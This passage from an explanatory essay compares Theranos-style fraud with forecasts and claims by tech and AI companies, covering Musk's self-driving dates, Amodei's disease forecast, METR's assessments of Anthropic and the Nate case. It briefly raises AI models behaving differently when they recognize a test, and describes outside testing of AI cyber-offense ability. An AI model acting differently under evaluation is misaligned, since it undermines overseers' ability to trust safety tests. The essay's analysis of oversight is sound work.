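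Milton promoted Nikola directly to small investors through interviews and social media. In 2022 a federal jury convicted him on three fraud counts and acquitted him on a fourth. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, while he was free pending appeal. The pardon removed his punishment but did not make his claims about the truck true. By then Nikola had delivered working trucks to customers and filed for bankruptcy, but neither event affects whether the 2018 video was honest.

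Magic Leap, a Florida company developing a headset that overlays digital images on the real world, released a similarly misleading video in March 2015. It appeared to show an employee shooting robots that burst through the office walls, and the caption described a game "we're playing around the office right now". The technology news site *The Information* reported in December 2016 that a special-effects company had made the video and that no such game existed at the time. The headset went on sale in 2018 with a much narrower field of view than the video implied.

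Prosecutors never charged anyone at Magic Leap over the video. Its caption looks like a false statement of present fact, as Milton's claim was, but it is harder to show that the video influenced anyone's investment, because Magic Leap was a private company and many of its large investors had tried working prototypes, which Milton's audience could not do. The lack of charges does not make the caption honest, and the caption could easily have misled software developers or job applicants deciding whether to commit to the headset.

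### Was Theranos typical?

One reading of the case is that Holmes merely took normal start-up behavior further than most. The Irish Times' *Where does hype end and fraud begin in Silicon Valley?* calls Theranos "part and parcel of the valley hype apparatus" and notes that the industry coined the word "vaporware" for products that companies promise but never deliver. Holmes's lawyer Wade made a similar argument, asking jurors to view the company through "the lens of everyday life of a company in Silicon Valley", according to BenefitsPRO (2021). The prosecutor Robert Leach had already argued that lying to get money is "a crime on Main Street and a crime in Silicon Valley", Fierce Biotech reports.

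Weisberg takes the opposite view and calls the case "just an outlier". He notes that fraud prosecutions of technology executives are very rare, partly because lies are hard to separate from aspirations. But if that difficulty deters prosecutors, the rarity of trials is weak evidence of how often founders lie. Prosecutors also have less reason to examine a company that succeeds, so a founder who lied early and later delivered may never face questions.

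Dyck and colleagues' figure of 1.85 percent for detected fraud among better-funded start-ups is a better guide. In a separate 2023 study of large public companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light. If the same were true of start-ups, the real rate would be about 5.5 percent. Theranos would then be far from unique, though more than nine in ten companies would still be free of fraud.

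These figures favor Weisberg's view of Holmes's conduct. Start-ups often make overoptimistic forecasts, but there is no evidence that most founders put other companies' logos on their own reports or invent past revenue. The Irish Times is more persuasive about the investors, who had heard so many extravagant promises from successful companies that another one did not alarm them.

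## How to judge a founder's timeline

Holmes and Balwani gave partners and investors dates as well as claims about what their machine could already do. A founder who promises a product in two years can be honest and still be wrong by a decade, and nobody can check the prediction until the date arrives. An outsider can still find out how much of the product works today, which results are due before then, and how accurate the founder's earlier forecasts were. It also helps to know which required step is slowest and what the founder gains from being believed.

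### The dates Theranos gave

| Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on Theranos's own analyzer in Walgreens stores | Late 2010 | No Walgreens service until September 2013 |
| Testing on the miniLab in Theranos's central laboratories | September 2013 | The miniLab never tested a patient's sample there |
| Any test from a fingerstick | End of 2014 | 57 percent of tests in the last quarter of 2014, by Theranos's own later count |
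| Service in 800 or 900 Walgreens stores | End of 2015 | Little more than 40 stores |

Theranos signed its contract with Walgreens in July 2010, so the first of these forecasts covered six months at most. But the miniLab was still not ready three years later.

Honest companies miss dates too, but they tell their partners which step failed and how the plan has changed, so the partners can better judge the next date. The SEC alleges that Holmes and Balwani never told Walgreens or Safeway about Theranos's technical difficulties. The rewritten Walgreens contract of 2012 postponed putting machines in the stores, but only for regulatory reasons, and it was still based on the miniLab working in the central laboratories from the first day.

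Holmes and Balwani met the September 2013 launch date by using Edisons and third-party analyzers instead of the miniLab. Anyone who checked only the date would have thought their forecast had come true. According to the SEC, Balwani also told laboratory staff to use code names for the third-party analyzers in the company's computer systems, which hid the substitution from other employees. Walgreens could have judged the forecast better if the contract had tied the date to a specific result, such as 50 kinds of test running accurately on the miniLab.

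Theranos missed later dates too. Fortune (2016) reports that Partner Fund Management said in its lawsuit that Theranos had told it in January 2014 that any test a customer requested would need only a fingerstick by the end of that year. In late 2014, Balwani was forecasting hundreds of new Walgreens stores for 2015. That December, he met Walgreens executives to discuss a much looser arrangement, in which Theranos would only rent space in the stores. Safeway and Theranos had been discussing a similar change since 2013. According to the SEC, Balwani did not tell investors about any of the Walgreens developments.

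In 2016, Holmes presented the miniLab as a new device, seven years after the company began work on it. Some critics called the presentation a "bait-and-switch", according to Fortune (2016).

Because Holmes and Balwani hid the early failures, most investors in 2014 didn't know that Theranos had repeatedly missed deadlines. They could have learned part of this history by asking Walgreens what Theranos had promised in 2010. Old presentations are useful for checking a founder's timeline because the founder can no longer revise them.

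### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy in 1979. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 university students when they would finish their final-year theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56. They had also estimated how long the work would take if everything went as badly as possible, and even that estimate, 49 days, was too short.

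Kahneman had made the same mistake. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo, describes a team that Kahneman had joined in Israel to write a school curriculum. Its members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, but hadn't thought to use it. The team finished eight years later.

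Kahneman and Lovallo called the team's first approach the inside view, because its members looked at their own plan and imagined how the work would go. A forecaster taking the outside view sets the plan aside at first and looks at a reference class, a set of similar past cases. The inside view tends to produce dates that are too early because a plan lists the work people expect to do and leaves out illnesses, failed parts and departing colleagues.

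The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of similar projects, finds how far each one overran, and places the new project within that distribution. In 2004 the British Department for Transport adopted the method for estimating costs. Railway planners willing to accept a 20 percent chance of going over budget had to add 57 percent to their estimate.

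The method also works for dates. Suppose half the projects in a class took more than 1.5 times as long as planned, and a fifth took more than 2.5 times as long. A founder with a project in this class who promises a product in two years has an even chance of delivering it within three. Someone who wants to be 80 percent sure should allow five years.

Real projects often run late or over budget. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner found that only 8.5 percent of the more than 16,000 large projects in a database had met both their budget and their schedule. Most of these were projects like railways, dams and computer systems, so they are an imperfect guide to start-ups. In 2014, Ethan Mollick studied a closer match, design and technology projects that had raised money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and found that only about a quarter delivered on time.

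Flyvbjerg attributes only some of this to innocent optimism. Planners who compete for money also have a reason to understate costs and delays, because the most attractive estimate often wins. The students in the thesis study gained nothing by fooling anyone, so error alone can produce a large overrun. But an investor should still ask whether a founder uses the same forecast in private. Balwani didn't, as his revenue projection for 2015 was about nine times the figure in the report from the firm that valued Theranos's shares.

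The hard part of the method is choosing the class. Someone judging Theranos in 2010 could have compared it with medical devices, start-ups or earlier attempts to shrink laboratory equipment, and might have got three different answers. A founder can also object that nothing like the new product has ever existed. That is sometimes true, but it's a poor argument for an early date, because an unfamiliar project usually has more ways to go wrong.

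### Five likely steps

A plan can be late even if every part of it is likely to be on time. Before Theranos could put miniLabs in stores, it had to add the missing testing methods, show that each assay was accurate, manufacture the machines, satisfy regulators and train staff. If each of these five steps had an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the chance that all five would do so was

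0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33, or 33 percent.

| Chance that each step is on time | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

A founder might therefore answer questions about each step honestly and confidently and still give a date that will probably slip. For the whole plan to have an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, each of the five steps would need about a 96 percent chance.

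Real steps are rarely independent. If the same shortage of money would delay all five, they tend to be late or on time together, so the chance that all are on time is higher than 33 percent, though never above 80. Spare time in the schedule also helps, because a step that finishes early can make up for one that finishes late. It is worth asking a founder how much spare time the plan contains, because if there is none, the date depends on nothing going wrong.

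### Elon Musk's self-driving dates

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has forecast self-driving cars so often that his past forecasts can serve as a reference class for judging his new ones.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | A car capable of full autonomy | About 2018 | Missed |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without touching the controls | End of 2017 | Missed |
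| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |
| January 2025 | A paid service in Austin with unsupervised cars | June 2025 | Opened on June 22 with a safety monitor in each car |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to about half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026 | Production of the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel | April 2026 | Met, at a slow rate |
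| January 2026 | Robotaxis in dozens of major cities | End of 2026 | Eight metropolitan areas in early December |

Musk made the 2019 forecast at an event for investors. According to Fortune (2019), he said that all the cars Tesla was then making had the equipment to drive without human intervention and needed only a software update. Unlike the forecast of a million robotaxis, this claim was about cars Tesla was already making, and it was also wrong. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Tesla would have to replace the computers in cars of that generation whose owners had paid for self-driving software.

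"Sometimes I am not on time," Musk admitted at the same event, as quoted in The Next Web's *Elon Musk's roadmap for Tesla robo-taxis in 2020 is riddled with potholes* (2019). Tesla's shares fell 3.9 percent that day, so investors had not simply believed him. But an early date was still worth a lot of money to Tesla, which raised more than $2 billion by selling shares and bonds the next month and was already charging customers thousands of dollars for self-driving features it had yet to finish.

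Tesla now has a driverless service, which is more than Theranos ever had. It began carrying the public in Austin without a safety monitor in January 2026, and by early December it had expanded to five metropolitan areas in Texas and three in Florida. Texas had authorized 1,958 of its cars to operate without drivers, up from a fleet of about 420 in September. That is about 0.2 percent of the million that Musk had expected by 2020. Waymo, a competitor owned by Google's parent company, was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week by October. In September it led by about 200 million driverless miles, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

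At Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, 2026, Musk said the company would sell "a few" Cybercabs to consumers that month, although it had not finished the software that private owners need (Levin, *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*). He also gave a new date, the end of 2027, by which Tesla's cars should be able to drive themselves anywhere in the world (dpa-AFX, *Musk*, 2026).

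His earlier predictions give a rough way to correct his latest one. In October 2015 he expected full autonomy in about three years, but the first public rides without a monitor came a little more than ten years later, 3.4 times as long as he predicted. In April 2019 he expected robotaxis in at most a year and three months, and they took 5.4 times as long. If his current estimate of 13 months is off by the same factors, the date falls between mid-2030 and late 2032. That range could be too pessimistic, since he is now extending an existing service and in 2015 nobody knew how to build one, or too optimistic, because driving everywhere is harder than driving in parts of eight cities.

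Musk has done better with promises about when a factory will start or a service will open than with promises about how well the software will drive. Tesla can decide when to open a service but not when its cars will be safe enough to run without supervision. When a founder has a mixed record, the most relevant forecasts are the founder's earlier ones about the same kind of problem.

### Forecasts about AI in mathematics

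Forecasters have also been far too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The specialists' median answer was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. On average, the specialists gave an 8.6 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 percent.

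In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on the 2026 problems, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. By then, AI had also produced new research. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, according to The Decoder.

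The likelihood ratio compares two forecasters by dividing the probabilities they gave to what happened. In February 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published estimates of the chance of a gold medal by 2025. Christiano gave 8 percent and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. The result doesn't prove Christiano wrong, because about one in twelve events given an 8 percent chance should happen. But it was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so it should double the odds that his view of AI progress was the better one. It was also 3.7 times as likely on the specialists' average forecast as on the superforecasters'. These ratios are modest, and one contest is not enough to rank any of the forecasters.

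The outside view contributed to the error. Computers had improved slowly at this kind of mathematics, and a forecaster who extended the trend would have expected a long wait. But the money and computing power behind the systems were growing quickly, so past progress was a poor guide. Mathematics also has no slow step that depends on the outside world, unlike building a railway or testing a drug. A company can give a model thousands of problems, check the answers automatically, train it on the successes and start again the same day.

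In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI timeline in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

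Patel was right to update, because he had recently underestimated the same technology. The more closely another field resembles mathematics, the better his conclusion applies to it. AI research partly resembles mathematics, because most experiments run on computers and produce a score, but the largest take months. In fields where an answer takes years to check, even a better researcher has to wait for the result.

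### Dario Amodei's forecast about disease

Medicine is one of those fields. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (quoted in *Disease relics*, Reece, 2026). Several critics compared him with Holmes. She had said that her machine was already testing patients, whereas Amodei made a forecast, which can be judged by his grounds for it.

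In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expected "powerful AI", meaning systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, perhaps as early as 2026. Millions of copies could work at once, design experiments and direct laboratories. He argued that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He predicted that biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

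The essay was more careful than the video. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay made the timeline depend on powerful AI arriving first and described different goals for the four diseases. For cancer, Amodei thought cases and deaths might fall by 95 percent or more. According to Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026), he repeated the forecast of five to ten years in September 2026, after Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes.

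*Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects replies to the video that two well-known figures in medicine posted on X. David Ricks, CEO of the drug company Eli Lilly, thought the outcome would be amazing but was "not likely". He wrote that much of biology is still unknown and that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that sets the pace for everything else. The cardiologist Eric Topol called it "impossible" to cure all these diseases in ten years, although he is very optimistic about what AI can do for health.

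Published data support Ricks about the slowest step. In a 2016 study of drug development costs, Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen found that an average of 96.8 months, or about eight years, passed between the start of human testing and approval. The industry group BIO reported an average of 10.5 years for the decade to 2020. At the first average, a drug would have to enter human trials by about October 2028 to win approval within ten years of Amodei's statement. At the second, it would have had to enter them by about May 2026, before he made the statement.

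Faster drug discovery helps less than it seems to. If a drug takes four years in the laboratory and eight in trials and review, doing the laboratory work ten times as fast cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4. And most drugs that enter trials fail. BIO found approval rates of 5.3 percent for cancer drugs, 4.8 percent for heart disease, 5.9 percent for neurological diseases and 7.3 percent for psychiatric ones. AI might raise these rates considerably by choosing better candidates, but only trials can confirm that it has.

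Amodei anticipated this objection, arguing in the essay that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, and that a drug with a large effect gets through faster. The statistics support this, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug with three times the effect needs only a ninth as many patients, for example 200 instead of 1,800. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine went from its first human dose to authorization in nine months, and the leukemia drug imatinib took about three years.

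But even a small trial takes a long time if the disease progresses slowly. Moderna could quickly find out whether its vaccine worked because thousands of people were catching Covid-19 every day. To show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to wait for untreated volunteers to develop the disease, which can take many years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign such as a blood test. Lecanemab, one of the few drugs that slow Alzheimer's, entered human trials in 2010 and won full approval in 2023. It slowed patients' decline by 27 percent over 18 months.

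Approving a cure would not eliminate a disease either. Since late 2014, doctors have had pills that cure about 95 percent of hepatitis C patients in a few months. But the World Health Organization estimated that about 50 million people still had the disease in 2022, because many did not know they were infected or could not get treatment. Hepatitis C is also an unusually easy case because it has one cause and one short cure, while cancer is hundreds of diseases and researchers do not know what causes most mental illness.

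The statement also requires success against all four diseases. Even with a generous 50 percent chance for each, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent if the outcomes were independent. The true figure could be higher because the same AI systems would work on all of them.

Almost none of Amodei's medical forecasts have come due. His record on AI is mixed but far better than Musk's on self-driving. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. By the autumn that was true of some teams at Anthropic but not of programmers in general, though AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. His date for medicine has not slipped since 2024, because five to ten years from 2026 still ends in 2036. However, he no longer mentions the conditions.

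Amodei had a clear reason to sound confident, since he was speaking in a video to promote Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). He had published the same view two years earlier, so the sale cannot explain why he holds it, but it might explain why he put it so strongly. Ricks has an interest too, because Eli Lilly sells drugs for several of these diseases. Topol's objection is harder to discount as self-interested, since he has promoted AI in medicine for years.

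Taken literally, the forecast is very unlikely to come true. A weaker version, in which AI helps produce several treatments far better than today's within ten years, is quite plausible, and the mathematics forecasts suggest that slow past progress is not a good reason to rule it out. Investors can start checking the forecast before 2036. If Amodei is right, drugs with unusually large effects against all four diseases should be in human trials by the end of 2028, and some should have won approval by the early 2030s after three or four years of testing instead of eight. An investor could ask Anthropic today which drug candidates it expects to meet those dates.

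## Whether the comparison fits AI companies

Critics compared Amodei with Holmes over a single medical forecast, but others apply the comparison to AI companies in general. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Theranos made large promises, raised vast sums and made claims that outsiders could not check. Its claims were false.
2. AI companies also make large promises, raise vast sums and make claims that outsiders cannot check.
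3. AI companies' claims therefore deserve the same distrust.

Comparing AI companies to Theranos works only if the features they share explain what went wrong at Theranos. Large promises and large investments don't explain much. Moderna had both, and when frauds are rare, most companies that have both are honest. Holmes and Balwani could maintain their claims for years because few outsiders could test the machine. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether outsiders can check AI companies' claims, which varies widely from claim to claim.

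The ratings in the table's last column measure how closely an outsider's position resembles that of a Theranos investor in 2014, not the companies' honesty.

| Claim | Who can check it | Resemblance to Theranos |
|---|---|---|
| What a released model can do | Anyone with an account | Slight |
| That a computer-checked proof is correct | Anyone who runs the checking software | None |
| What a model can do with its safeguards off | Testers with special access | Moderate |
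| How much AI speeds up a company's own research | Evaluators who see internal records | Strong |
| That a model is safe | Nobody completely | Moderate, since the company may not know either |
| What a company is doing with unreleased models | Staff and invited evaluators | Strong |
| That software, not people, does the work | Anyone who sees the operating records | Strong |
| Revenue | Auditors and investors who ask for accounts | Strong |

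### The case for distrust

Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about AI and its risks have come mainly from the companies that develop it, and that the Trump administration has encouraged those companies to police themselves. Companies can also profit by marketing abilities that may not exist. Thais (2024) argues in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that this leaves customers, regulators and outside researchers to check the companies' claims, often without the necessary skills or access.

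In an October 2024 essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that a graph from an OpenAI employee gave him "major Theranos vibes". Until then he had generally avoided the comparison because OpenAI kept releasing products that customers could try. The graph showed AI progress rising steeply through past models and into the future. Its vertical axis had no label, but its horizontal axis had real dates, which made it easy to mistake the curve for data. The step from GPT-4 to a later model, o1, looked three times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Marcus knew of no measure that would give that result.

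Marcus still thought WeWork was the closer parallel. WeWork rented out shared offices and reached a valuation of $47 billion in early 2019, but its attempt to go public failed that year and it filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Its offices were real, but investors lost money because the business was worth far less than they had paid. An AI company's investors could lose money in the same way even if its models did everything it advertised.

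Later events support Marcus's reluctance to use the Theranos comparison. He complained that OpenAI had not yet delivered GPT-5 or the video generator Sora, and both came out within a year. His objection to the graph is still valid, because its curve had no scale and so no result could contradict it.

Tyler Shultz, the Theranos whistleblower, is more worried about smaller companies. Constantin reports that Shultz finds it hard to tell something "truly unique and new" from a "ChatGPT wrapper", an application that sends users' requests to another company's model and displays the answers. Shultz said that anyone who wants to deceive people has a great opportunity now, and that investors should stop sending founders $100,000 after a half-hour coffee.

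Shultz is right that a demonstration can't show whether a company built its own technology. A wrapper, which relies on another company's model, can still give good answers, much as visitors to Theranos got results from third-party analyzers. Customers may not care, but an investor paying for original technology should, because competitors can copy a wrapper and the model's supplier can raise its prices. The investor can ask for the company's bills from model providers and have an engineer trace where the software sends each request. Shultz's point applies much less to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which supply the models that wrappers use.

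### Released models and computer-checked proofs

Anyone with an account can give a released model problems the company has never seen. Suppose a company says its model completes 80 percent of a certain kind of programming task, but the true figure is 60 percent. A customer who tries 100 such tasks would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing 80 or more successes. Thousands of customers can run such tests, and competitors have an incentive to publish bad results. A Theranos customer could also buy a test, but needed a second laboratory to check the result.

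Some users of AI are in a similar position. A programmer can run the code a model writes, but a patient who asks about a symptom may not be able to judge the answer. When users can't judge the answers themselves, a specialist has to check them before anyone can say how good the model is.

Mathematical proofs are the easiest claims to check. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the previous ones. Readers still need to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, but they can do so without following the whole proof.

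Nobody has to trust Anthropic or OpenAI to accept a theorem their models have proved, so the comparison with Theranos fails here. But a proof does not show how many other problems the model failed to solve. A company that says its model can solve most problems of a certain kind is making a statistical claim, and outsiders cannot check that claim without seeing the failures.

### Tests by outside bodies

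Some abilities are too dangerous for the public to test. Companies train their models to refuse help with cyberattacks, so testers need a version without those safeguards to measure the underlying skill. The British government's AI Security Institute does this kind of testing. It tests the world's most capable models before companies deploy them, according to a minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026).

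On December 1, 2026, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on two OpenAI models. Both broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. This is strong evidence because the institute built the network itself and a weaker model had failed on it. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result does not show how they would do against a well-defended company.

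CMS had the legal power to inspect Theranos without notice, but AI testers mostly rely on companies to give them access. In one such test, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. But it based its judgment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary of the test.

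These terms fall short of independent verification because Anthropic supplied most of the evidence. They are still much better than the drug-company reports Holmes altered. METR approved the final text and disclosed the conditions, whereas Pfizer had not approved the report carrying its logo.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders cannot use an AI company's products to measure how much AI speeds up its internal research. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its records. Over eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

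METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and may not hold for messier work. METR based its main public measurement on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
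|---|---|
| Overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

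Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone are consistent with steady progress and one jump, and that the faster pace becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the finding.

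Readers cannot check the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

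A committee of British MPs asked for METR's full report in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. A confidential copy would meet Anthropic's stated objection, since the committee could read it without passing it to competitors. Anthropic could still fear a leak, though it has already trusted METR with the same information.

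METR's involvement makes this claim more credible than anything Theranos said about its laboratory. The evaluators saw the records, reported disagreements among themselves and criticized Anthropic, which had invited them. But their access depended on Anthropic, and METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Without METR, an outsider judging Anthropic's claim would have been in much the same position as a Theranos investor.

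### Why a company might understate its progress

METR's main criticism was that Anthropic had claimed too little. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, acknowledging that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

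The public statement matched the central estimate but did not say how close that estimate was to two. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

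Holmes had reason to exaggerate what her machine could do, whether she was speaking to investors, partners or reporters. An AI company's incentives depend on its audience. Reporting rapid progress attracts investors, but in a risk report it can bring the company closer to limits it has set for itself. An observer who discounted every number an AI company publishes would therefore have estimated this speed-up less accurately.

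Other figures from the same company can make progress look faster than it is. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, explains that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job.

In a simple economic formula, if coding contributes a share *s* of research output and everything else stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output by 8 to the power *s*. With a share of one-third, output doubles (8^(1/3) = 2). If AI uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but he assumed the new code was as good and concise as the old, and some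 of his colleagues disagree with him.

### Safety and unreleased models

Safety is harder to establish than ability. One success proves that a model can do something, but no number of clean tests proves that it will never fail. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate after *n* independent tests without a failure could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. After 3,000 clean tests, that is one in a thousand, so a model used 10 million times a day could fail 10,000 times a day. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use and that the model behaves the same way when it can recognize a test.

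A company can also reach a sound conclusion on poor evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review that May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and in its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

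An outsider who hears that an AI model is safe is about as badly placed to check the claim as an investor who heard that Theranos's Edison device was accurate. Holmes, though, could have learned the truth from her laboratory director, because laboratories have reliable reference methods for measuring vitamin D. No such method exists for the safety of an AI model, so a company that overstates it may be honestly mistaken. The lack of a reliable method is a reason to doubt the company's claim without assuming that anyone is lying.

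An AI company knows whether its statements about its unreleased models are true. On November 30, 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the extra time would improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. He also said Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects including alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

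Outsiders cannot see when the training would otherwise have begun. The announcement also helped Anthropic, whose shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But a false statement would be risky, because many employees would know and shareholders could sue. Amodei's account is probably true, but the public has only his word for the size of the change. It would have helped if METR had checked how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and more capable models, as planned, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

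### Nate and the SEC's cases

The closest match to Theranos among AI companies is Nate, a shopping app that Albert Saniger founded around 2018. He told investors that its AI could complete a purchase on any shopping site after a single tap, "without human intervention" except in unusual cases, and he raised more than $40 million. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The SEC filed a parallel civil case.

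The indictment alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", according to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Nate had some real technology, which Saniger had bought from another company and hired data scientists to develop, but it could never complete purchases consistently. He allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate and told employees that the figure was a trade secret. These are allegations, and he is presumed innocent unless convicted.

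If the charges are true, Saniger did much the same thing as Holmes and Balwani had done with third-party analyzers. Customers got what they ordered, so a successful purchase did not show whether a person or software had completed it. An investor could have run a better test by placing many orders at once. Suppose 200 workers were on duty and each purchase took three minutes. They could complete about 67 a minute, so 1,000 simultaneous orders would keep them busy for 15 minutes, while software could process many of them at once. The investor could also have insisted on seeing the dashboard. *The Information* raised doubts about Nate's technology in 2022, three years before the charges, according to Inquirer's *Former CEO charged with fraud for faking AI*.

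The SEC has brought several other cases over false claims about AI:

| Company | Date | Claim the SEC called false or misleading | Result |
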